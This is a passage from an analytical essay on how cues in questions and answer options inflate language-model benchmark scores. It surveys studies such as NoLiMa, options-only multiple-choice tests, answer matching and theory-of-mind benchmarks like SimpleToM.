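| Evidence selected using | F1 |
|---|---|
| The target question | 29.62 |
| Another question about the same paper | 6.92 |
| A general instruction to summarise | 3.16 |

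The larger model was given the target question in all three conditions, yet its score fell by more than three-quarters when the evidence was selected using a different question. With no text, it averaged 9.65 on three English benchmarks, including Qasper, so evidence selected without the target question was probably about as useful as none.

The experiment exaggerates how much a question helps in ordinary reading. A limit of 256 tokens fits only a paragraph or two, and a looser limit would have included more of the right evidence by chance. Zhang and colleagues also trained the classifier on question-answering data, which may have put the summarising instruction at a disadvantage. Many Qasper questions are about details that a reader would have no reason to keep without knowing the question. The same difficulty arises whenever a program has to compress a text before anyone has asked about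 it.

Questions also guide where human readers look. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, tracked people's eyes as they read passages from English tests for Chinese high-school students. In three experiments, participants saw the question before the passage. They averaged 298 to 506 words a minute and spent longer on words that other people had marked as relevant to the question. In a fourth experiment, participants read the passage before they knew the question. They averaged 225 words a minute, and a word's relevance to the question no longer predicted how long they looked at it.

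These passages shared few words with their questions. The longest string they shared averaged 1.8 words, and a program that picked answers by matching words did no better than chance, so the participants probably used the meaning of the question to decide where to look. A person taking a reading test gets much the same help from the question as a model does, so human scores are a fair comparison on the test itself. But they don't measure how well either would do without that help.

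### Tests without shared words

The best-known test of whether a model can locate information in a text is the needle in a haystack. A tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks the model about it. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *NoLiMa* that the question usually repeats the needle's words. In the standard version, 90.5% of the words in the question also occur in the needle, compared with 6.9% in their own benchmark, NoLiMa.

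In one NoLiMa needle, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. The question asks which character has been to Dresden, so answering it requires knowing that the opera house is there. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony. The team hid needles like this at 26 positions in text assembled from books, after removing anything that could be mistaken for another answer.

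The 12 models tested mostly did well on short texts. At 32,000 tokens, ten fell to half their short-text score or less, and GPT-4o dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%. Step-by-step reasoning helped but didn't solve the problem. On the ten hardest question–needle pairs, OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9% to 31.1%.

To find out how much the missing words mattered, Modarressi and colleagues varied the question for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. These are its results at 32,000 tokens:

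| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repeats the needle's words | 98.5% |
| One step away from the needle | 56.2% |
| Two steps away | 25.9% |
| Two steps away, with four names as options | 87.2% |

The text was equally long each time, so length alone can't explain the low scores. The model could find a sentence among 32,000 tokens almost every time if it was given some of the words. The options restored most of the lost accuracy because one of the four names was in the needle, which gave the model a word to look for.

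Misleading words also lowered scores. When the team added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, GPT-4o could keep 85% of its short-text score only up to 1,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 before. *UNREAL* (2026) also reports that adding passages retrieved by a search for the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than adding the same number of random passages.

Some newer models are much better at this. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers. One question asks who can't eat brandade. The needle is a sentence stating that Stuart is vegan, and in one version of the test a second sentence elsewhere connects the dish to his diet. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each cited the needle at least 95% of the time, and the linking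 sentence even more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the needle only 64.6% of the time, although the answer depends on it. It cited the linking sentence 21.4% of the time, which may be harmless, since a model that learned in training that brandade contains fish doesn't need that sentence.

Small models still rely heavily on shared words. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 75.4% on an ordinary question-answering task with 32,000 tokens of text, but only 4.0% on NoLiMa at the same length.

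Search software has the same weakness. Many systems split the text into pieces and show the model only those that a separate program rates closest in meaning to the question. For the two-step questions about Banerjee and colleagues' million-character texts, such a search had to return about 202,000 characters to guarantee that they included the evidence, so the question narrowed the search by only a factor of five, or 2.3 bits.

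Even when the question is stated, a model can fail if it has enough text to search. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on picking out relevant documents for queries from MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark. The model's recall at the first position was 95.0% with 500 documents in the prompt but 16.2% with 10,000.

### Evidence that is only implied

In NoLiMa, a model needs outside knowledge to connect the question with the needle. *IMPLIRET* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) uses documents that imply the relevant fact without stating it. One query asks which bag costs $1,600, and the right document says that a Prada bag costs $2,000 and a Gucci bag is 20% cheaper. Other queries ask about a date when the document says only "seven days ago", or about a country when it mentions only a landmark. Prices, dates and places are normally among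 the strongest cues in a question, but here the right document doesn't contain the ones in the query.

The best of six search systems scored only 14.91 out of 100 on a measure of how close to the top it ranked the right document. Language models could make the inference when they had only the right document to read, with o4-mini scoring 92.74 and GPT-4.1 scoring 88.05. When that document was one of thirty similar ones, their scores fell to 55.54 and 22.90. A keyword in the question would have shown the model which document to use, leaving it one calculation to do. Without a keyword, the model has to work out the implied price or date in every document, or guess which ones to check.

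For DetectBench, Gu and colleagues chose 3,928 detective puzzles whose evidence a reader can't find by matching words. In one puzzle, someone kills an author named Irena Wilson around the time of a power cut. The property administrator says he saw a man hurrying down from her floor but couldn't tell whether the man had been in her room. The answer key names the administrator as the killer, on the grounds that he must have been on her floor to see the man leave it and was therefore lying. The reader has to pick out these two remarks from a page of other suspects and motives.

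Fifty students answered a sample of the puzzles and underlined the sentences they had found useful. They got 74.1% of the answers right, and their underlining scored 64.7 for overlap with the annotated evidence. GPT-4 Turbo got 56.5% right, with an evidence score of 44.4. When Gu and colleagues gave it the evidence, its accuracy rose to 64.8%, closing just under half of the gap with the students. The rest of the gap presumably comes from reasoning about the evidence or from debatable answers in the puzzles, including the one about the administrator. These results date from January 2024, and current models may well have overtaken the students.

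Most of the puzzles are under 200 tokens long, so the hard part is recognising which details matter rather than searching the text. Extra length makes the puzzles harder. When the team padded 300 of them with unrelated Wikipedia articles, to an average of about 10,800 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo's evidence score was only 11.6.

NoLiMa, ImpliRet and DetectBench require the model to recognise evidence by its meaning, but their questions still indicate in advance what the evidence is for. NoLiMa asks for a character, so the answer must be a name. An ImpliRet query includes the price, date or country that the right document implies. DetectBench states that there has been a murder and lists four suspects.

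### Questions for models that can search

A model with a search tool has to find the passage itself, but it still takes its search terms from the question, so the cues matter as much as before. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for *SealQA* for which a Google search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. For the hardest set, they kept only 111 questions that several models had failed to answer in 10 to 15 attempts.

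GPT-5 correctly answered 15.3% of these questions from memory and 43.2% with search. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 5.4% to 1.8% with search, and from 22.4% to 11.0% on a larger set of 254 questions. The scores are low partly because of how the team selected the questions. GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search, while DeepSeek-R1 only received Google results in its prompt. Even so, DeepSeek-R1's results show that search can lower accuracy when the obvious search terms lead to the wrong pages.

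The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches at all. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave commercial models 200 questions about news that was probably too recent for their training data, and 200 about general knowledge. Some of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". This table shows how often each model searched on the news questions:

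| Model | No time cue | Time cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82% | 98% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 77% | 99% |
| Mistral Small | 2% | 34% |

A fourth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, searched about equally often with and without a cue, but Pathirage and Srijomkwan couldn't confirm that their method of detecting its searches worked. Searching more could have helped Mistral Small the most. It answered correctly in 38 of the 39 cases where it searched, but it didn't search on most of the news questions.

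Pathirage and Srijomkwan sorted the questions after the fact instead of adding and removing dates, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Their prompt also told most of the models to search only for current information or obscure facts, which would encourage them to rely on dates. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a coding error, and it still searched more often when a question had a time cue. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on only 1% of the general-knowledge questions, so they distinguished fairly well between what they knew and what they didn't. But only one of those 200 questions contained a time cue, so part of that success may have come from the wording.

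### Users give cues too

A natural objection is that real users also ask cued questions. A building manager who wants to know what happened to the brake linings will type "brake linings". On this view, the cues are part of the task, so a test without them would be less realistic.

The reply is partly convincing, but a user who doesn't know the answer has to guess how the text will word it. Users' questions therefore often contain weaker cues than SQuAD's questions, whose writers could see the answer.

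In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) show how useful a question's cues can be. They stored long documents as files and gave models the question and commands for searching the files and reading short excerpts. They compared this selective reading with putting the whole text in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, whole text | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT 5.6 Sol, whole text | GPT 5.6 Sol, selective |
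|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |

RULER and BABILong are more elaborate needle tests, while AA-LCR and LongBench v2 use mostly real documents. On the plain needle test, GPT 5.6 Sol processed about 0.2 million tokens when it read selectively, compared with 13.5 million when it received the whole texts. It made fewer mistakes with selective reading, even though it skipped more than 98% of the material.

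Belcak and colleagues attribute the perfect needle scores to words shared by the question and the needle. The models worked similarly on other tasks. One LongBench v2 item requires a translation from Kalamang and supplies a 19,000-line grammar of the language. The model searched for a word from the sentence it had to translate, then read 36 lines around one of the matches.

These results support the reply for people who arrive with a question, because searching for the question's words works well. They also suggest that removing shared words may not be enough to remove the cue. Belcak and colleagues' models had a command that suggested variants of a search term, and a capable model can generate its own. Asked which character can't eat fish, it could search for "vegan", "vegetarian" and "allergic". Belcak and colleagues didn't test their models on NoLiMa, but a model with a search command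 might do much better on it than the models that had to read the whole text at once.

Their broader conclusion goes further than the evidence. They write that they have found no task that inherently needs a long context, though they allow that such tasks may exist. They also observe that these tasks require only a small amount of information from each document. But all seven of their long-document benchmarks come with stated questions or tasks, and only someone who knows the question can tell which information is enough. For LongBench v2, the model was instructed to search for the entities and claims that each answer option depended on. A model given only a maintenance log and asked what needs attention has no such list. It could still read the log in sections and take notes, but it would have to decide what was worth noting.

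Some software tasks come with a description of the problem, and others don't. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a code repository and a real report of a problem, and the model has to find the relevant code itself. GPT 5.6 Sol resolved 84.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems in Belcak and colleagues' standard set-up. A security audit of the same repository might start with no report. Giving the model only the faulty function would be a strong cue of another kind, because it would show where the flaw is but not what it is. Testing a model on the same flaws with a report, with no report, and with only the faulty function would show how much its success depends on each kind of help.

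## Cues in the answer options

Answer options help a model beyond what the question already provides. Because they include the correct answer, a model can reject any answer of its own that isn't listed and try again. It can also rule out the wrong options without being able to explain why the remaining one is right, or compare the options with each other and ignore the question. In the lift log item, brake linings appear in three of the six entries, while the door tracks, the lamp and the emergency phone appear in one each. A reader given the log and the options but not the question might well pick the brake linings anyway.

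### Correcting for chance

Some correct picks are luck. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. If *p* is the share of correct picks and *k* the number of options, then

corrected score = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, about ten guesses will be right and it will score about 70%. The correction for guessing gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60, the share it knew.

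Suppose the model can rule out two wrong options on each of those 40 questions. It gets about 20 right and scores 80%, which the formula corrects to 73%. Some of the extra 13 points are deserved if the model used knowledge of the subject to rule out the options, but none are if it used their length. The corrected score is the same in both cases.

Adding answer options makes a lucky guess less likely. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one incorrect sentence among 100 Korean sentences, where a blind guess succeeds 1% of the time. Models that did well with few options often lost much of their advantage, and models tended to pick options near the top of the list when uncertain. But a list of 100 options is also harder to read, so fewer lucky guesses can't explain the whole drop.

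### The same complaint about students

Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick alternative to grading essays. As Chandak and colleagues recount, he later warned that tests built on them reduce learning to finding shortcuts. Medical educators call the problem cueing. In *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) pointed out that doctors don't get a list of choices in real life. They piloted questions that 266 medical students had to answer very briefly in their own words. Multiple choice is still the most widely used written format in health education, according to Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*.

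Some people in medical education doubt that cueing does much harm. *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* cites scores 11 points higher on multiple-choice than on open-ended questions, but argues that this may not matter, because examiners can adjust the grades if the open-ended questions reveal nothing new about the students. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* cites a review by Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, who concluded that question format has less effect on what a test measures than people tend to think. The paper contrasts this with the view of Sam's group that students who practise many past questions get better at excluding wrong options without getting better at diagnosis.

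To find out which students benefit from answer options, an examiner needs each student to answer the same questions with and without them. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* describes such an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned students to start with one format, then gave them the same questions in the other, and students couldn't return to a section they had finished. If a student fails to produce the correct answer and then picks it from a list, the list probably helped, although some of those picks will be lucky guesses.

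For language models too, a fixed deduction would work only if the options helped every model equally.

### Answering without the question

Researchers can also test models on multiple-choice benchmarks by removing the question and showing only the answer options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this with four open-weight models and three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, many at college level) and HellaSwag (common sense). In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter would have. Llama 2 answered 58.5% of HellaSwag correctly, 33 percentage points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

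To test for memorised answers, the team gave the models each question with four identical copies of the correct option, or with blank options, so that only a model that remembered the letter could choose correctly. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. When they judged each option separately, they did worse on ARC and MMLU than when they saw all four, so part of their success came from comparing options. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, a model may pick the even one.

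Finally, the team asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC items for which Llama 2 guessed a question that the options could answer and then chose the correct answer. In 42% of these, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original.

Training a model on the options alone exposes more of the cues. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the correct option without the question, then tested it on items it hadn't seen. The last column of this table corrects for chance.

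| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Three of these benchmarks are revisions meant to be better tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options where MMLU has four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra ones, and the trained model could often tell them from the correct answer. TruthfulQA went from four options to two after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well with four. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, yet its options-only score is higher than HellaSwag's 87%.

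These results show that the options contain cues, but not that an ordinary model uses them. Before fine-tuning, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given just the options. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model given the question won't necessarily rely on these cues.

### Exploiting flaws or inferring the question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that models that answer correctly without seeing the question often aren't cheating. They gave 12 newer models only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The team then sorted 180 of the models' written explanations by strategy.

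Some of the strategies were poor. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Another item asked how best to demonstrate an exothermic reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because everything else belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

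Without seeing the question, the models more often recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or inferred the question than they used shallow tricks. Shallow tricks were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model's explanation for an ARC item included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original 83% of the time if the model chose the right option and 9% if it didn't. Students with partial knowledge guess in much the same way.

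A model that has guessed the right question will usually answer it correctly, so the gap between 83% and 9% shows that inferring the question works, but not how often models rely on it. The explanations may also leave out some of what led to the choice, although they passed three standard checks, including one for whether they mentioned cues that the researchers had planted in the options.

Models may also do well from the options alone because they remember them from training. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) kept each correct option but replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions. On MMLU, Qwen2-72B's options-only score fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. Shuffling the original options made almost no difference. The team suspected that models had memorised whole sets of options, and tested this by training Llama 2 7B on the items from 15 MMLU subjects.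 Its options-only score on those subjects rose from 30.8% to 63.1%, compared with a rise from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 other subjects.

This shows that leaked items can produce high options-only scores, but not that they produced Qwen's. Replacing the wrong options also makes the question harder to infer, because the new set no longer belongs to a single question, so a model that was reasoning from the options would lose points too.

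The dispute matters for judging whether a model has bypassed the skill the test was meant to measure, but it matters less for the argument about format. A model needs the answer options to spot the odd one out, infer the question or remember the set, and a person who asks an open question doesn't supply any.

### How many items have shortcuts

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to separate shortcuts from inference. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer an item from the options alone and guess the missing question. The tool takes a majority vote on the answer, and a language model judges whether the guessed question matches the real one. If the answer is right but the question doesn't match, the tool flags the item as having a shortcut. The best judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of a test sample.

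The team ran the tool on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. It flagged 31% of the HellaSwag items and 12% of the MMLU items. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the items without seeing the question, but the tool flagged only 6% because the guessed question usually matched the original.

The tool can overcount or undercount shortcuts. It counts lucky guesses as shortcuts, so if the models recovered the question for half of a four-option benchmark and guessed blindly on the rest, it would flag about 12.5% of the items. MMLU's 12% could therefore be entirely luck, though HellaSwag's 31% is too high for that. But the tool doesn't flag an item when the model recovers the question, even if the model had memorized it. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so TruthfulQA's 6% may be too low.

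The flagged shortcuts had little effect on the scores of ten models tested on complete items. Average accuracy was 77% whether or not an item had a shortcut, and removing the flagged items left the ranking unchanged. Badly written items had a larger effect. The team checked every item against 19 rules that educators use, such as making the wrong options plausible and avoiding vague wording. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of the items broke at least two rules. Accuracy averaged 75% on those items and 83% on the others, and removing them moved some models two places in the ranking. These flaws make a test harder, so they can hide some of the help that models get from the options.

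Repairing a benchmark can add new flaws. The share of items in which an option marked wrong was actually correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The answer is "zero", but "does not change" is marked wrong.

### Replacing the correct option

Another approach keeps the question but removes the correct option. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The study kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice.

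All six models did worse when the correct answer was missing from the options. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues reasoned that the medical content hadn't changed, so a model that had worked out the answer should have detected that it was missing. They took the drop as a sign that the models were matching patterns.

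But the substitution also changes the task from picking the best option to deciding that every remaining option is wrong. This is harder when a question asks for the best treatment and the second-best is still on the list. The clinician couldn't confirm "none" as the right choice for 32 of the original 100 questions, which suggests the difficulty is real. Bedi and colleagues didn't test any doctors, so nobody knows how far human scores would have fallen.

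Models may also have learned to avoid "none of the above" itself, since exam-writing guides advise against using it. *None of the Others* (2025), which introduced the substitution as a general technique, reports scores corrected for chance, so blind guessing would score about zero. Several models scored below zero, some as low as −0.33, the score for answering every four-option item wrong. These models were therefore being drawn to the wrong options or avoiding "none".

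DeepSeek-R1 still chose "none" on 57 of the 68 questions, so it usually did not need the correct answer to be listed. The weaker models' results are harder to interpret than those of the strongest models, because their drop in accuracy reflects both the loss of a cue and a harder task. Adding "none" to every question and making it correct in only some of them would help to separate these two effects.

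### Withholding the options

The most direct remedy is to ask the question without the options. Chandak and colleagues recommend a method called answer matching. The tester first selects questions specific enough to have one correct answer. The model then answers in its own words, and a second model checks the reply against the reference answer.

On the mathematics problems where this matching agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based grader, agreement for multiple-choice results was only 0.26 out of a possible 1. In most of the disagreements, the tested model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer. When it judged each option separately as true or false, its average score was about the same as with free answers, roughly 50%. But agreement on individual problems was still only 0.43, so a format can get the average right while crediting the model for the wrong problems.

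Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by more than 20% across the models when they had to write their own answers, and the best model scored 60%. The rankings also changed, with GPT models tending to rise and Llama-4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropping sharply. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably. These shifts suggest that subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct for cueing, at least for these models. Free-response testing cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer replies when given options.

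Removing the answer options makes the test smaller and narrower. Many multiple-choice questions rely on the options to show what kind of answer the writer wants. Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that don't, which removed more than half of their original set and left a larger share from science and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague reply or several answers at once.

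In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025) first show the model only the question and have it write out its reasoning. A matcher, which may be the same model or another one, then receives the reasoning and the options, but not the question, and picks the option that best fits the reasoning. For mathematics problems, the first stage replaces the numbers with variables and asks for a general formula. The second stage turns the formula into code and runs it with the original numbers.

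These are the results on GPQA-Diamond, in per cent:

| Model | Standard test | Same model matches | GPT-4o matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3 | 31.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3 | 30.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 41.4 | 40.4 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47.0 | 42.4 | 46.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 58.1 | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| Best minus worst | 37.4 | 21.2 | 12.1 |

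Yan and colleagues conclude that standard testing exaggerates the differences between models. Without the answer options, the larger models lost points and some smaller models gained. On one ARC question, Phi-4 found the right answer by going through the options, but without them it wrongly stated that the nucleus is not part of the atom. Options can also mislead a model. Qwen 2.5 7B began a quantum mechanics derivation correctly, then changed it to match one of the options. Without them, it finished the derivation correctly.

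The size of the effect is less certain. Llama's standard score is below the 25% expected from guessing, partly because the grader often couldn't find an answer in its output. Without Llama, the standard gap is 27.8 points, compared with 21.2 when each model does its own matching. The narrowest gap depends on GPT-4o, which may be choosing some options itself instead of matching them to the explanation. Yan and colleagues told the matchers not to solve the problem, but options-only tests show that strong models can often pick the right option without the question. When given explanations written by experts, the matchers chose correctly at least 95% of the time, but this check doesn't show whether they also pick the right option when the reasoning is bad.

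The order of the six models also stayed the same with GPT-4o as matcher, apart from a tie at the bottom. Chandak and colleagues compared more models, many of them closer in ability, so ranks could change more easily. Their method is also stricter because it keeps a wrong answer wrong, whereas a matcher that has to choose an option can turn a wrong or vague answer into a correct pick. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) uses a similar two-stage test and instructs the matcher to choose the closest option even if the model's answer is imperfect or incomplete.

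## Noticing what matters without being asked

A benchmark without answer options still gives the model a question, but a manager who opens the lift log at work doesn't start with one. The manager has to search the log, which can mean three different things, and a model can be good at one of them and poor at the others.

### Locating, noticing and finding the question

Locating starts from a stated question, such as which two entries about the brake linings conflict, while noticing does not. A reader who has only the log must see that a supplier's phone call on 19 March casts doubt on a repair a week earlier. Noticing also takes some judgment about what is important. The mechanic did clean the door tracks before replacing the lamp, but telling the manager this would be no use.

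Finding the question means working out what somebody now needs to ask. Suppose two readers notice the conflict in the lift's log. One asks which entry has the wrong date and sends the log back for correction. The other asks what is on the lift's brakes today and takes the lift out of service until someone has looked. The log never states the second reader's question, which is the one that could prevent an accident.

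Readers sometimes bring a question to a text, so they only have to look for the answer instead of noticing what matters. An experienced manager, for example, may read every log while asking "Did each part arrive before someone fitted it?" Checklists work the same way. A model can therefore make up for poor noticing by asking itself good questions. A test builder can also remove the need for noticing by supplying the question, perhaps without meaning to.

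### The same stories with a less helpful question

In *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) took the very helpful questions in a benchmark called ToMi and made them less helpful. ToMi tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. In one story, Owen leaves while a suit is in the cupboard, and Nathan then moves it to a basket. The question is where Owen will look for the suit, and the answer is the cupboard, because he doesn't know Nathan moved it.

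The team's version, Thinking for Doing, uses about 500 of the same stories, each with an added sentence saying that both characters plan to use the item soon. The model has to choose which character would benefit most from its help, or "none of the above". The answer is Owen, for the same reason as before, but the question no longer mentions Owen or the suit's location.

| | Where will Owen look? | Whom to help? |
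|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% |
| PaLM 2, large | 87% | 30% |
| PaLM 2, small | 87% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 15% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 26% |
| People | 100% | 90% |

The two tasks have different guess rates, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable. With the usual correction for guessing, GPT-4 falls from 86% to 32%, a larger drop than the drop in the raw scores. The small PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 scored below chance, so something must have drawn them to the wrong options. The human figure of 90% is the share of stories on which at least 19 out of 20 people agreed, a stricter standard than the one applied to the models.

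To find out where the models went wrong, Zhou and colleagues gave them three kinds of hint. One was that the useful information was about an item's location. Another gave the inference itself, such as "Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard". Both raised scores considerably, in some cases to near the human level. A third stated background assumptions, such as that the cupboard and the basket are in the same room, and made little difference.

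The location hint is the most revealing because it doesn't mention Owen's belief. It indicates what kind of question is relevant, much as "check when the parts arrived" would for the lift log. GPT-4 could often work out the rest, so its main difficulty was identifying the question.

The team also wrote a prompt that made models come up with their own questions. It told them to predict what each character would do next and what difficulties might arise, then to consider whether acting now would help. GPT-4's score rose from 50% to 71%, while a plain instruction to reason step by step made little difference. The prompt gives models a hint that someone may run into difficulties, but it also raised GPT-4's score from 31% to 76% on 20 stories about social blunders, in which the model had to choose whom to comfort. When the researchers fed GPT-4 irrelevant predictions about the original stories,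 its score fell to 42%.

The drop from 93% to 50% reflects more than a failure to notice what matters. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn that harder versions of a test tend to add demands unrelated to the ability being tested. Thinking for Doing adds answer options and requires the model to infer what Owen needs from what he believes. The hints are better evidence of a failure to notice than the drop is, because they restored much of the lost accuracy without removing those demands.

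### Using a fact that the question doesn't mention

In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 answered direct questions about a character's beliefs almost perfectly, but did much worse when it had to use a belief that nobody had asked about.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories avoid words such as "notices" or "believes", so a model has to know that nobody can see through the can. Each story comes with three questions, which in this case ask whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable.

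| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would score 50% on each question. Three of these models scored well below that on judgment, meaning they usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as if she knew about the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its written reasoning assumed that the neighbour knew or suspected what was in the box.

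Gu and colleagues then showed each model the awareness question and its own answer again before asking what would happen next. GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely changed either score. The specific reminder added no information beyond the model's own earlier answer, but it identified which fact was relevant to the prediction.

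The gap also appears in newer models. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, tested some of these models on 297 of the stories. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 87.2% on awareness and 31.0% on behaviour and judgment combined, while DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 90.2% and 55.4%. Luna was on a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek had its reasoning switched off, so these results don't show what the strongest models can do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied only small open-weight models and describe the size of the gap in frontier models as an open question.

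Results are mixed when tests require models to act rather than predict what others will do. *EnactToM* (2026) compares how well models act on other characters' beliefs with how well they answer questions about those beliefs. On its hard tasks, a Gemini Pro model scored 6.7% for acting and 63.3% for answering. On the standard tasks, it scored higher for acting (39.2%) than for answering (27.5%). Acting also requires planning and coordination, so the low acting score on the hard tasks may have little to do with whether the model notices what matters.

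SimpleToM's gap is also hard to interpret because the main character never knows the hidden fact. The answer to the awareness question is therefore always "no", and the purchase or other action is always reasonable. A model that said "no" to every awareness question would score 100%. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, a tiny model, OpenJev-0.6B, scored 3.7% on awareness and 83.5% on the other two questions. With so low an awareness score, it can hardly have answered the other questions by working out what the character knew. A tendency to say "yes" would explain the pattern better.

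Matched pairs would fix this, as they do for unanswerable questions. Each story would have a partner in which Mary has seen the mould. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports scores on a reworded version of ToMi that suggest some strong models would do badly on the partner stories. The reasoning model o1-preview answered every question about a false belief correctly but only 36% of those about a true one. It seems to have attributed false beliefs too readily, which is a kind of false alarm.

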